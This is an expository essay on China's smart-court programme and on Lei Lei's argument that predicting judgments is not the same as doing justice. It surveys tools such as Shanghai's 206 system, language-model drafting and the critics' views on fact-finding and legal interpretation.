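# Lei Lei on judicial AI, smart courts and whether algorithms can deliver justice

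## China's smart courts and Lei Lei's three articles on them

Smart courts (智慧法院) are China's programme to use digital systems and AI in filing, trials, the enforcement of judgments and court management. Every Chinese court takes part to some degree, so smart courts are not a separate kind of court. The programme includes everything from websites for filing a claim to software that drafts a judgment. Judicial AI (司法人工智能) is the AI within the programme that helps courts with tasks from finding similar cases to proposing an outcome. Lei Lei (雷磊), a legal theorist in Beijing, published three articles between 2022 and 2026 on what such systems can do in a court and how far courts should rely on them.

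### How the programme began

The Supreme People's Court, which heads the Chinese court system, launched the programme in 2013 with a five-year plan for information technology. Papagianneas (2024) traces its development in *Smart courts, smart justice?*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University. The programme first produced three national websites. One streams hearings, one lets parties follow their case, and one, China Judgments Online, publishes decisions. China Judgments Online held more than 137 million decisions by November 2022, although the court had begun to cut back public access in 2021. The websites were meant to make the courts more open, but they also gave the courts a huge digital store of past judgments, which most of the later software uses. The court first used the phrase "smart court" officially in its 2016 work report. A 2017 opinion (a directive to lower courts) defined the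 term and required every court to work on becoming one.

China had practical reasons for building smart courts. Courts had lost public confidence in years when official policy favoured mediation over judgment, as Papagianneas explains, and caseloads then grew steeply while staff numbers did not. Outcomes in similar cases also varied too much, a complaint behind the official slogan "same case, same judgment" (同案同判). Software could make the courts faster and more consistent. It could also give senior staff more control, since a system that records each step lets them see who did what and when. The plan for 2019 to 2023 described an "iron cage" of data around the people who decide cases.

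China's central government set the aims and left much of the development to local courts and the technology companies they hired, and the results differed a good deal. Jilin province moved its existing procedures online for all kinds of cases. Zhejiang built a fully online track for disputes from Alibaba's shopping sites and ran it on Alibaba's data and cloud services. General claims about "smart courts" are hard to test because the name covers quite different systems.

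### What the tools do

Similar-case search is the most widespread tool. The Supreme People's Court launched its version, Faxin, in 2016, and a later release is built into the software judges use to handle their files. That release extracts the legal relationship, the facts and the points in dispute from the digital file, then gives the judge matching cases and the provisions that may apply. Cases the Court has designated as guiding come first. Sentencing tools use the same material to give the judge a reference range based on the penalties in comparable cases.

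Drafting tools fill a template with the parties' names, the claims and the basic facts from the file. They suit routine matters such as drunk driving or small loans, where the reasons can be short. Once a judge has written a draft, a deviation warning system compares it with earlier judgments in similar cases and alerts the judge, or a supervisor, if it falls outside the usual range. The *Development Report on China's Court Informatization* (2017) already listed both document generation and deviation warnings among the main parts of "intelligent trial". Shanghai has since widened the idea. Shanghai High People's Court's procurement paper, *上海“数字法院”（二期）－数助监督子系统建设项目采购需求*, calls for alerts from filing until after judgment, covering procedural slips and signs of corruption as well as faults in the decision.

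### Shanghai's 206 system

The best-known system handles criminal cases in Shanghai. It is called 206 after 6 February 2017, the day senior Communist Party officials assigned the Shanghai High People's Court to build it. The court worked with the city's police and prosecutors and with iFlytek, a company that specialises in speech recognition. The stated purpose was to prevent wrongful convictions. Police collect the evidence and prosecutors bring it to court. Judges have less institutional power than either, so they find it hard to reject that evidence. Software that applied the same checks to everyone would catch flawed cases early and give judges some backing.

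Cui (2017), in *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*, explained how the system works. Cui Yadong was then president of the Shanghai court, so the account comes from the side that built the system. The program turns the scanned pages and recordings in a case file into text, extracts the people, events and relations, and compares the result with a checklist of the evidence that each offence requires at each stage. By October 2017, legal staff had drawn up checklists for seven offences, with 1,039 separate points to examine. According to China Daily's *Technology in the interest of justice* (2017), the system drew on an analysis of 591 Shanghai homicide cases from the previous five years. The checklists were backed by a database of almost 17 million items, about 16 million of them court documents.

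The system's output is mostly advice, and the judge still decides the case. It shows investigators which evidence a case still needs. If an item is defective, or two items conflict, it displays a warning, which China Daily called a "red light". Global Times' *Shanghai uses artificial intelligence system to streamline justice* reported that it can detect contradictions between a suspect's successive confessions. It also gives judges similar cases, a sentencing reference and draft documents. Jiang (2019), in *China uses AI assistive tech on court trial for first time*, described a hearing on 23 January 2019 at which the judge, the prosecutor or the defender could ask for a piece of evidence and the system put it on a screen for everyone present.

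The system's trial run began in May 2017 with 25 police units, prosecutors' offices and courts, and covered four offences. By the end of October the system had taken in 65 cases with 20,192 pieces of evidence and had found 48 flaws, about one for every 420 pieces. Cui does not report how many flaws the system missed or how many of its warnings were wrong, so these figures do not show whether it made verdicts safer.

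In *司法人工智能*, a 2022 study of the 206 system, Liu Zifan (刘子凡) observed that police, prosecutors and judges all use the same program. A prosecutor who checks police evidence with the software the police used will very likely reach the same view. The later check therefore adds little, which weakens the safeguard that the project set out to strengthen.

### Official enthusiasm and actual use

Two years into the boom, *热与冷* ("Hot and Cold"), by Zuo Weimin (左卫民) (2019), a law professor at Sichuan University, found very strong interest in legal AI among officials and academics but little use of it in court. Chinese publications on law and AI had risen from at most 10 to 15 a year before 2016 to 288 in 2017. Judges in one city told Zuo that their similar-case system could not find precise matches and that its cases came mostly from a few provinces, such as Henan and Shandong, and were concentrated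 in certain years. Many used commercial search engines instead. Some judges in Jiangsu's lowest courts said they had never used the province's much-advertised "smart trial" system. Another scholar, whom Zuo cites, reported that the 206 system could check whether evidence met the formal requirements but had trouble assessing its substance.

Zuo blamed the data as much as the software. Few judgments were online for some types of case, such as corruption trials and suits against the government. Published judgments also omit much of what produced them, including the judges' discussion and their internal report on the case. Most of the products were general-purpose technology barely adapted to law.

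The interviews include no numbers, so they cannot show how many judges ignored the tools. But Papagianneas reports that the courts' own planners complained in the 2019–2023 plan that some courts put effort into building systems and little into using them.

All of this predates the large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Shenzhen's courts were the first to adopt the technology on a large scale. They began using an AI-assisted trial system on 28 June 2024, according to Yicai's (第一财经) *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), and within two years had used it in more than 600,000 civil, administrative and criminal cases. 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), a news item from a court visit, reported that by September 2026 the Supreme People's Court had built the system's functions into the national case-handling platform and was testing them in 23 courts across 11 provinces.

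The Supreme People's Court also has its own model. Its notice *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), dated 20 November, says the court trained the model on statutes, judicial interpretations and a large number of cases, and that some intermediate and basic courts are piloting it. The court is drafting rules for such systems, four years after issuing a first general opinion on judicial AI, *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022). Zuo was among the experts it consulted. One participant asked the court to consult more frontline judges, which is close to Zuo's 2019 complaint that the designers knew little about what those judges needed.

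Shanghai is buying the same kind of technology. The Shanghai High People's Court's *上海“数字法院”（二期）-技术底座子系统建设项目采购需求* requires tools to manage the prompts (written instructions to a language model) for case summaries and draft documents. In the newspaper commentary *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线*, competition-law researchers Chen Bing (陈兵) and Xu Qidi (徐启迪) (2026) write that courts now use AI to extract case information, search for cases and statutes, organise evidence, draft and proofread documents, and sort simple cases from hard ones.

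The coldness toward judicial AI in 2019 no longer describes Shenzhen, at least in terms of use. But a count of cases doesn't measure quality. It gives no error rate, and it doesn't distinguish cases in which the program organized the file from cases in which the judge adopted its draft.

### Three ways for a program to reach a legal output

Much of the argument over judicial AI is about how the program reaches its answer. In an invented example, a man took a phone worth 4,000 yuan, confessed, and gave it back.

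In a rule-based system, a programmer writes the statute out as conditions of the form "if A and B, then C". For example, if someone secretly took another person's property and its value passes a threshold, then the offence is theft and the sentence lies within a given range. A clerk enters the facts, and the program tests each condition and deduces the conclusion. Anyone can look up afterwards which rule produced the result. Cui traces the method to a legal reasoning program that American researchers built in the early 1970s. The method fails when a case has a feature that no rule mentions, or when the law uses a word such as "serious" that nobody has turned into a test.

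A statistical predictor starts from past judgments. Its builders describe each old theft case by a few features (the value, whether the defendant confessed, whether the goods came back) and record the sentence. The computer then looks for the weights that best reproduce those sentences. Suppose it arrives at this formula:

months in prison = 6 + (value in thousands of yuan) − 2 if the defendant confessed − 1 if the goods came back

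For the phone it gives 6 + 4 − 2 − 1 = 7 months. The formula takes two months off for a confession only because judges tended to do so, and it contains no statute and no reason for the reduction. A deviation warning compares a draft sentence with the prediction. If most real sentences fall within three months of the prediction, a draft of 14 months sets off an alert. Real predictors use many more features and more complicated formulas, and they can do well. Zuo cites an American program that went through two centuries of US Supreme Court history and got about 70% of the outcomes right, compared with 66% for legal scholars.

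A large language model also learns from past text, but it produces text instead of a number. In training, a computer adjusts the model's billions of internal weights to make it better at predicting the next word fragment in an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further, on legal material among other things, to follow instructions and give useful answers. When a judge asks for a draft judgment in the phone case, the model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the draft is complete. Many recent models first write out intermediate steps in the same way, which makes them much better at hard problems. The draft will look like a judge's work, with findings, citations and reasons, but because the model composes by probability, it can invent statutes, precedents and facts, as Chen and Xu warn. A common remedy is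 to have the program first search a trusted database and give the model the results.

Court systems often combine these methods. The 206 system used machine learning to help apply checklists written by lawyers, and the Supreme People's Court's new system connects a language model to the court's own case database.

### Lei Lei and the three articles

Lei holds the Qian Duansheng chair at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing and works in legal theory, the study of what law is and how legal reasoning works. Lei (雷) (2024), for instance, dealt with the basic concepts of legal scholarship in *新时代法学基本范畴的重构*. In the articles on courts, Lei asks the same kind of question about judicial AI.

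The earliest of the three, *司法人工智能能否实现司法公正？* ("Can Judicial AI Achieve Justice in the Courts?"), appeared in the fourth 2022 issue of the journal *政法论丛*, a few months before ChatGPT's release.

By the time of the next article, language models could write a passable judgment. In *司法人工智能时代仍有法学方法论的运用空间吗?*, published in *法学家* (The Jurist) on 15 November 2025, Lei (雷) (2025) asks whether legal methodology still has a use in the age of judicial AI. Legal methodology (法学方法论) is how lawyers establish facts, interpret the law, fill its gaps and justify their conclusions. Judges might seem to need none of these methods if a program can go straight from the case file to the judgment.

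In *数字司法的方法论立场*, published in the year's first issue of *学术月刊* (Academic Monthly), Lei (雷) (2026) turns from the programs to the courts and asks whether digital justice should be functionalist or normativist. A functionalist, in Lei's sense, sees courts as instruments of social governance and assesses them by results, while a normativist sees them as institutions that apply the law, are bound by it and protect rights.

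## Lei's case that predicting a judgment is not doing justice

Lei's 2022 article distinguishes substantive justice, which means reaching the right decision for the case, from procedural justice, which means that the court hears the parties and treats them fairly in reaching its decision. In *人工智能时代的司法公正* ("Judicial Justice in the Age of AI"), Li Ting (李婷) (2023), a legal scholar in Nanjing, summarises Lei as arguing that AI has defects it cannot overcome when the aim is substantive justice, because it is closed, passive and value-neutral.

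Li Ting also takes from Lei the idea that justice in an individual case is a "justice of empathy" (同理心正义). As Li Ting presents it, a society's prevailing values limit this justice, so it is not the judge's private sense of fairness. But it takes many forms and changes over time, so it is hard to write down as rules.

### Closed, passive and neutral

Li Ting's summary does not define the three properties, so any account of them is partly a reconstruction. Closedness probably means that a program can use only the information its builders and users give it. If the man in the invented theft case took the phone to call an ambulance, the sentencing formula has no input for that fact and still gives seven months. The objection is weaker against a language model, whose input can include a case file that mentions the ambulance.

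Legal theorists also use "closed" in a more favourable sense. Yu Chengfeng (余成峰, 2024), in *法律人工智能新范式*, links rule-based AI with normative closure, in which law decides by its own norms, and data-driven AI with cognitive openness, in which law learns from facts. A court bound by law is supposed to be closed in Yu's sense, so Lei's complaint makes more sense if it is about missing facts.

A passive program carries out its assigned task according to its data and instructions. Li Ting argues that such a program cannot adapt to the circumstances of a case or the needs of society, and that it learns the bad patterns in past judgments along with the good ones. A judge who thinks the courts have been too harsh on some group can depart from past judgments and justify the change. Newer models can generate follow-up questions and search for missing documents, so they are less passive than the software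 of 2022, though people still set their aims.

Value neutrality often appears on lists of AI's strengths, including Wang's (2022) in *The Possible Space, Inherent Limit and Prospect of Judicial Artificial Intelligence*, which also names speed and predictability as advantages over human judges. Lei considers it a defect, presumably because a judge has to decide how much each fact matters. "Neutral" can't mean "unbiased" here, since a program with no values to defend may still favour one group over another. Li Ting points out that a program can pick up judges' prejudices from their decisions and its developers' prejudices from the code.

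Lei's conclusion that AI cannot secure the right decision would then follow, because the right decision depends on the facts of the case and on an assessment of their importance. A closed program may lack some of the facts, a passive one repeats old assessments, and a neutral one makes no assessment of its own.

The last step needs more support. If substantive justice depends only on the outcome, a program could achieve it by matching what good judges would decide. Statistical predictors and language models learn from examples, so they could do this even though justice is hard to write down as rules. Lei could reply that the match will fail in unusual cases, but that is an empirical claim, and it weakens as programs improve. Lei could also reply that a decision is not just unless someone has weighed the case. But then justice no longer depends on the outcome alone, and Lei needs an account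 of what judging is.

### Judging as giving reasons

In *Is There Still Room for the Application of Legal Methodology* (2025), Lei describes judicial AI as finding statistical regularities in past judgments and using them to predict or generate an output for the present case. Lei denies that processing this data is the same as adjudication, or that calculation is the same as reasoning or argument. For Lei, judging is an activity of giving reasons (说理), in which the judge has to justify the decision to the parties and the public with reasons of fact and law. As long as courts keep to that requirement, they still need legal methodology.

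Predicting how a court will rule is different from deciding how it should rule. A lawyer who tells a client "you will probably lose" has made a useful prediction. But if the judge wrote "you lose because people in your position usually lose", the client would still not know why they lost. A judge also can't settle a hard case by asking what the court is likely to decide, since the judge is the one deciding.

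However, Lei's argument shows only that prediction isn't enough for a court committed to giving reasons, not that every court must have that commitment. Someone who sees courts mainly as a way to end disputes might accept an accurate forecast without reasons for a small claim. Lei (2026), in *Methodological Standpoint of Digital Jurisdiction*, accordingly treats the conflict between data computation and argument as part of the wider dispute between functionalists and normativists. The 2025 article separately argues that programs fall short in practice at finding facts and applying law.

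### An invented example: an 80% chance of a loan

Suppose a woman sends a man 50,000 yuan and later sues to get it back. She calls it a loan, and he says it was a gift. A program finds 1,000 similar transfers in past judgments. Courts held 800 of them to be loans, so the program reports an 80% probability that this one was a loan.

Because of this figure, the man's lawyer might advise him to settle, and a judge who was about to find for him might read the file again. But it is a poor reason for ordering him to pay, because the case depends on whether these two people agreed that he would return the money. A court that always ruled that the money was a loan would have matched the past judgments in 800 cases and contradicted them in the other 200, however good the evidence of a gift.

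The 80% also depends on which cases the program counts as similar. Suppose 100 of the transfers were between couples, and courts held only 30 of those to be loans. The figure is then 30% if the man and woman were a couple, and about 86% (770 out of 900) if they were not. A program can choose the features that predict best, but whether a court may hold those features against the man is a legal question.

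A critic could answer that all evidence depends on generalisations. If the man wrote "I'll pay you back in May", the judge relies on the belief that people who write this have usually borrowed money. But the message is connected to this transfer in a way the statistic isn't. The man probably wouldn't have written it if the money had been a gift, whereas the 80% would be the same either way. He can also challenge the message, for instance by showing that it was about another debt, while he can challenge the 80% only by arguing that he belongs in a different group.

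Individualized justice therefore allows generalizations. It requires the court to look for facts about this transfer that could change the result, let both sides contest them, and decide on that basis. But if the file contains only the transfer, a court that refuses to rely on the 80% will turn away some people who really did lend money.

Relying on the figure would also distort it. If courts ruled that the next 1,000 transfers were loans, the database would show 1,800 loans in 2,000 cases. The probability would rise to 90% even though people were lending and giving as before.

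### Explaining an output and justifying a judgment

Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of methods for showing why a model produced an output. In the loan case, an XAI tool might show that the round sum added ten percentage points and the lack of a family tie added five. Even if this accurately described the calculation, the man wouldn't know why he owes money. Li Ting asks for an explanation of both what the algorithm's rule is and why it is right to apply it.

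A language model, by contrast, can write a proper legal reason, such as that the message about May shows an agreement to repay. But that reason may have had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

*Explainability Obligation of Judicial Artificial Intelligence in the Context of XAI* approaches this through judicial candour, the idea that judges should be honest about their reasons. Candour has a subjective side, which concerns the judge's state of mind, and explainable AI (XAI) fails on that side because it supplies its explanations after the decision. The article proposes using interpretable AI, whose workings people can follow directly, for the key steps in a decision. The system's suppliers, the bodies that deploy it and the judge in the case would all have duties to explain.

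Interpretable AI would help with honesty but would not meet Lei's demand for reasons. Anyone can read the theft formula, but it contains no legal reasons.

Li Ting would build legal argument into the software. The program would give each side time to speak and would record both sides' objections. It would rate claims without evidence as weak, and it would not let anyone skip a specific statute in favour of a general principle. People would still supply the arguments, so this design fits Lei's view better than software that predicts judgments.

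### Comparing programs with real judges

In *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度*, Ma Changshan (马长山) (2020), a law professor in Shanghai, sees larger benefits from judicial AI. Ma argues that courts are moving from "access to justice" to "visible justice" (可视正义), in which people can follow a case online and the system records every step. Ma also expects more formal justice, meaning that courts treat like cases alike, because the same inputs go through the same model. This holds for a fixed formula, but a language model can produce two different drafts from the same file.

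Ma also gives a reason to think prediction could improve outcomes. The theft-sentencing model in Shanghai's 206 system learned from 300,000 cases across China, far more than any judge could study. Averaging over that many cases largely cancels out errors that judges make in different directions, but not errors they share. If the right sentence for the phone theft is six months but judges are usually a month too harsh, the average of 300,000 such sentences will be very close to seven months. Ma thinks shared bias is less of a danger because trained professionals decided the cases one by one, but common training can lead judges to share a mistake.

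Ma largely agrees with Lei on hard cases. One example is the case of Liao Dan, whose wife had kidney failure. Over four years, Liao used a forged hospital stamp to avoid paying more than 170,000 yuan for treatment. In 2012 a Beijing court convicted Liao of fraud but suspended the three-year sentence. Ma argues that such a case calls for a judgment of substance, which no calculation of probabilities can replace. Ma is unimpressed by accuracy tests, such as one in which a program matched the European Court of Human Rights' decisions in 79% of 584 cases. The program missed about 120 outcomes, and even a match doesn't show that the court was right. But a language model can now discuss the wife's illness and propose a suspended sentence, so how well programs handle such cases has to be tested.

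Ma considers the objection that a judge's mind is a black box too. Ma replies that human errors are scattered and that judges can reflect and correct themselves, while a faulty program repeats its error everywhere. Suppose judges get 50 of 1,000 loan cases wrong, across all kinds of people, while a program gets 30 wrong, all by mistaking gifts between partners for loans. One group then bears all the program's errors, and an appeal won't help if the higher court uses the same program. But a repeated error is also easier to notice, and one repair can fix it everywhere. Ma's reply is a good argument for testing programs and keeping appeals independent, but it doesn't show that judges are always the safer choice.

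Real judgments also fall short of Lei's ideal. Zuo observed that published Chinese judgments omit much of what produced them. Ma adds that leaders' written instructions (领导批示) can influence how a court decides. Judges anywhere may settle on a result by instinct and find the reasons later. If explaining a decision afterwards disqualifies a program, it seems to disqualify those judges too.

Lei's view can survive this objection if giving reasons is a public commitment rather than a report of the judge's thinking. Once a judge writes down a reason, the losing party can attack it, a higher court can reject it, and later litigants can ask the judge to stick to it. They can do this even if the judge decided first and found the reason afterward, but they can also do it when a program drafted the reason and a judge adopted it.

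Lei's colleague Zheng Yushuang (郑玉双) (2024), in *The Embedding of Artificial Intelligence in the Rule of Law*, is more hopeful and thinks that collaboration between humans and machines can reshape judicial fairness. In the loan case, a program might show the judge that the court had accepted messages like the man's as proof in some cases but not in others. The judge would have to explain the difference or think again. This could make the outcome more just, so Lei's 2022 argument is most convincing against AI that decides alone. Lei leaves room for Zheng's idea in the 2025 article, concluding that algorithms and legal methods should strengthen each other.

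### Reasoning and the authority to judge

*The possibilities and limits of AI in Chinese judicial judgment* (2022) states that AI can conduct legal argument, the opposite of Lei's view. Later events count against any general claim that machines cannot reason. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve a basic logic problem. Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof. The AI produced the proof by calculation, but it is still an argument. Law has no such checker, so success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success in court, but it would still be unwise to rest Lei's case on what machines cannot do.

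A separate claim is that the reasons for a judgment must come from someone entitled to give them, whereas a proof is valid whoever writes it. A law professor might write a better opinion on the loan than the judge does, but that opinion wouldn't oblige the man to pay. This claim doesn't depend on how well programs reason. However, a legislature could give a program legal authority, so the argument also needs a reason why it shouldn't.

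Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue, in work reviewed by the online journal Jotwell, that some kinds of robotic judging should not happen at all. They believe judgment should be "role-reversible", meaning that people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. Unlike a program, a judge could one day be sued over a loan.

People may also see a robot judge as unfair if they think a "day in court" means having another human decide their claim, a view discussed in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022). This matters because earlier research found that people obey the law partly because they consider its procedures just. Li Ting similarly values lawsuits as a chance for people to tell their story and seek redress. AI could therefore harm procedural justice as well, although Li Ting expects it to help there by treating similar cases alike.

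In *司法信任如何影响人工智能裁判的可接受度*, Lin Xifen (林喜芬) and Fu Zhangyi (付张祎) (2026) used a questionnaire to study how trust in the courts affects public acceptance of AI judgments. Trust could plausibly raise or lower acceptance, since people who trust the courts may accept whatever tools the courts adopt, while people who distrust judges may prefer a program.

In an experiment reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Benjamin Chen and Zhiyu Li asked 3,348 adults in mainland China to assess the same legal advice, which was correct but socially controversial. They attributed it to either an AI or a human lawyer and presented it with or without reasoning. Overall, the AI label made no difference to how reasonable participants found the advice, but legal advice, unlike a judgment, doesn't bind the person who receives it.

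Fujita and Watamura (2026) asked directly about disputes in Japanese samples of 1,384 and 596 people. Participants strongly preferred a human for conflicts between individuals. They were more willing to accept AI in institutional disputes, but mostly still didn't prefer it. These findings matter for public confidence in the courts, but they can't settle whether Lei is right, because a defendant could be owed reasons even if most people were content without them.

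## Whether algorithms can find facts and interpret law

Lei argues in the 2025 article that programs are not good enough to take over most of a court's reasoning. In Lei's view, algorithms cannot properly construct the facts of a case from the evidence. Their cognition is limited, and they handle evaluative latitude (评价余地), the room a legal standard leaves for the judge's own assessment, poorly. Lei also holds that algorithms cannot replace creative interpretation of the law. Nor can they genuinely fill gaps, which means deciding cases for which the law has no rule, or correct rules by departing from their wording when it would lead to the wrong result.

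"Cannot" might mean that today's programs fail or that no program could ever succeed, and these claims need different evidence. Lei's Chinese phrase for the limit on cognition (现实认知能力限制) can refer to what algorithms can do now. The Chinese abstract also describes algorithms only as weak at handling evaluative latitude, while the English version describes them as not responding to it at all.

### A drunk ride on a modified bicycle

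An invented case under an invented statute shows how the tasks differ. Police stop a drunk courier riding home on an electric bicycle. The bicycle left the factory with a top speed of 25 km/h but now reaches 41. Driving a motor vehicle while drunk is a crime, while drunk cycling brings a small fine. The statute counts every powered road vehicle as a motor vehicle, except electric bicycles "designed for" no more than 25 km/h and weighing no more than 55 kg. It also lets the court acquit if the circumstances are "clearly minor".

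The judge has to find out what happened from the factory plate, a police speed test, a repair-shop receipt and the courier's statement that she bought the bicycle second-hand and never noticed the change. The judge also has to interpret "designed for", which could refer to the factory's design or to the bicycle as somebody rebuilt it. "Clearly minor" leaves room for judgment too, as the courier rode only 300 metres along an empty lane, but at twice the alcohol limit.

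Suppose she also injured a pedestrian, and the law requires insurance for motor vehicles but not for ordinary bicycles, while no insurer will cover a rebuilt bicycle. The law then has a gap, because no rule settles whether she owes the pedestrian what an insurer would have paid. A court would consider this question in the pedestrian's civil claim, since criminal courts generally may not fill a gap against the accused.

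As an example of correction, suppose instead that she left the motor alone and fitted a child seat, which brought the bicycle to 56 kg. Under the rule's wording she was driving a motor vehicle, but a judge might make an exception because the seat made the bicycle no faster.

A judge makes a value judgment when deciding how much something matters, such as road safety compared with fair warning to riders. Discretion is the freedom to choose among results the law allows. Judges need little of either to apply the speed test, but a lot of both to decide what is "clearly minor".

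### From evidence to facts

In *人工智能与事实认定* ("Artificial Intelligence and Fact-Finding"), Li Zheng (栗峥, 2020), a professor at Lei's university, examined what a program would need in order to find facts. Someone has to turn the evidence into data. The program then has to combine the data and express the result in terms people understand.

Li Zheng illustrates the first difficulty with a bloody knife. A judge considers the victim's blood, the fingerprints on the handle and the fit between blade and wound together. The software of 2020 could match a fingerprint or a face to a stored one without understanding what the match meant for the case. This part of the argument is dated, because many language models now accept photographs as well as text. A current one could read the courier's factory plate and point out that it conflicts with the speed test.

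To combine the evidence, Li Zheng suggests Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the courier knew about the change, which is odds of 2 to 3. Then the police find that the receipt is in her name. If such a receipt is eight times as likely to turn up when the rider knew as when she didn't, the odds become 16 to 3, or about 84%. (Li Zheng's formula multiplies the probability itself rather than the odds, which here would give an impossible 320%.)

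The arithmetic is easier than the judgments it depends on. Someone has to estimate the factor of eight, because no database records how often innocent riders have receipts like this one. Someone also has to notice how the pieces of evidence are connected. If the repairer testifies only from the same receipt, a program that multiplies by eight again will report 98%, although the court has learned nothing new. A language model may well spot the connection, which the formula has no way to detect.

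*Construction and Risk Prevention of Big Data-assisted Judicial Proof in Digital Age* accepts that big data can make fact-finding more accurate, for instance by helping to organise the evidence. It also warns that people in awe of the technology could turn it into a new trial by ordeal, in which general patterns replace an assessment of the case.

Li Zheng sees belief as a different kind of obstacle. A judge who convicts must be convinced of guilt. A program could treat 90% as the threshold for belief, but Li Zheng objects that reaching a number isn't the same as being convinced. The article also claims that no algorithm can reproduce the intentions behind human speech, because these come from our biology, yet it concludes that researchers will overcome the obstacles one by one, starting with small datasets on narrow problems. These two views are hard to reconcile. If the law requires a convinced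 human being, better software won't help, because the limit is legal rather than technical. If the law requires only accurate findings, it matters much less whether the program believes them.

Lei discusses evaluative latitude under fact-finding, which makes sense because courts need facts stated in legal terms. "She rode home" is not enough, since the offence requires that she drove a motor vehicle. In *数字司法的法律推理困境及其法理因应* ("On Legal Reasoning Dilemmas of Digital Justice"), Yang Zhiwen (杨知文), a law professor in Shanghai, likewise argues that this legal construction of facts cannot be turned into data. Yang adds that similarity between cases is hard to standardise. An earlier conviction for riding a factory-built fast bicycle resembles the courier's case only if it doesn't matter who made the bicycle fast, which is the point in dispute.

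Computer scientists tend to see the same difficulty as an engineering problem. *System L* (Li, Feng and Ng, 2026), a proposal for a legal reasoning system, describes a driver who hits someone pushing an electric bicycle over a crossing. The bicycle's plate gives a top speed of 28 km/h. The legal issue is whether the person pushing it counts as a pedestrian, but the description doesn't raise that question, so the system has to connect the plate with a legal category by itself. Li and colleagues consider existing methods weak at this. They add that legal software usually treats the facts as fixed, whereas the theft of a laptop may become a case about trade secrets once someone looks at the files. They propose training models on cases that people have marked up with the relevant facts and issues. They haven't tested this, so the proposal doesn't refute Yang, but it shows that "cannot be turned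 into data" needs an argument.

### Sentencing once the facts are settled

Shen, Liu and colleagues, in *Bridging Legal Expertise and LLMs* (2026), tested ten language models on an easier task. They gave the models the factual descriptions from 3,000 Chinese judgments on causing a traffic accident and asked them to choose among three sentencing ranges: under three years, three to seven years, and more than seven.

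The researchers tried three methods. They asked each model directly, asked it again with the relevant law supplied, and then asked it only to pick out which facts were present. For the third method, legal experts had listed 19 facts that affect the range, such as the number of deaths and whether the driver fled, and had linked them with logical operators such as "and" and "or". This logic produced the range from the facts the model picked out.

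GPT-4o got 65% right when asked directly, 81% when given the law and 92% when given the experts' logic. The weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 34%, 38% and 80% in the same three conditions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out intermediate steps, scored 91% when asked directly and 92% with either kind of help.

These scores are less impressive given that the sentence was under three years in 2,468 of the 3,000 cases. A program that always chose the lowest range would have scored 82%. Only three of the ten models beat that when asked directly, though nine did with the experts' logic. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the low scores don't show what current models can do. DeepSeek-R1's result already suggests that a better model needs less help from hand-written rules.

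The experiment bears on only a small part of Lei's argument. Judges had already found the facts and written them up, so the models never had to choose between conflicting witnesses. The models also had little room for judgment, because the experts' list consisted largely of items like "two persons die". Shen and colleagues explain that Chinese judges choose a range, settle on a rough sentence within it, and then adjust that sentence for other circumstances. The models only chose a range, and most of the discretion lies in the other two steps. Their answers were scored against the range the court had chosen, and no second group of judges sentenced the same cases, so the scores can't show whether a model does better or worse than a judge would.

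### Putting numbers on values

Ji Weidong (季卫东, 2019), a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, proposed a way to make value judgment more objective in *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal Argument in the Age of AI"). Ji accepts that people's values differ but thinks lawyers can partly standardise the criteria they use. One starting point is a German scholar's catalogue of 64 legal maxims, including "doubt benefits the accused" and "protect society". Ji also takes up a Japanese proposal for a value function, which scores a decision on standards such as fairness, impartiality, speed and cost, then combines the scores using a weight for each standard.

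Ji suggests deriving weights from the connections between legal arguments. In Ji's example network of six arguments, one is linked to four others, the most of any, so it ranks first if the program only counts links. But if a link to a well-connected argument counts for more, that argument falls to third, behind two arguments with three links each. Both calculations are correct, and the network doesn't determine which one a court should use.

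Other weights could be based on how often a principle appears in judgments or the media, but frequency is a poor measure of importance. Lawyers may seldom cite a principle because nobody disputes it, and a public outcry about electric bicycles wouldn't make the courier's ride more serious.

Ji concedes that computers cannot make value judgments or decide which of several valid norms takes priority, and warns that algorithms could displace argument in court. Ji aims to help people argue, and so disagrees with Lei less than one might expect from the mathematics.

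Language models have changed the problem, because they can discuss "clearly minor" without a value function. A model can weigh the short ride and the empty lane against the alcohol level and propose a result. Ji's complaint that programs lack common sense is also much weaker than it was in 2019. But it is hard to say what handling latitude well means, since two good judges might disagree about the courier. Consistency isn't enough, because a model that always acquitted riders like the courier might still be too lenient. Zhang and Xu (2025) found that language models reach high technical consistency in judicial work, with both good and bad effects, and that social acceptance lags behind.

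### Calculating an interpretation

Interpretation is creative when the words allow several readings and the judge must choose one and defend it. Wen Rong (温荣) (2025), in *法律解释的算法驱动及其应用规范* ("Algorithm-Driven Legal Interpretation and Its Norms"), argues that parts of this work are calculable. Many legal terms, such as "serious" or "reasonable", are matters of degree. The Hand formula, for example, defines negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it is expected to prevent. But Wen also cites research in which most people judged what is reasonable by what they commonly see others do. Someone therefore has to decide which quantity is legally relevant before a program can measure it.

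Wen then scores competing interpretations of a term such as "close relative". Each argument's score is the product of the method's weight, the strength of the evidence and the reliability of the calculation behind it. In Wen's example, wording and statutory context support one reading, while purpose and social values support the other. The last column deducts points from each argument based on how far its result departs from the others' results.

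| Argument from | Weight | Evidence | Reliability | Score | After deductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 5 | 3 | 0.7 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Statutory context | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Purpose | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Social values | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 5.2 |

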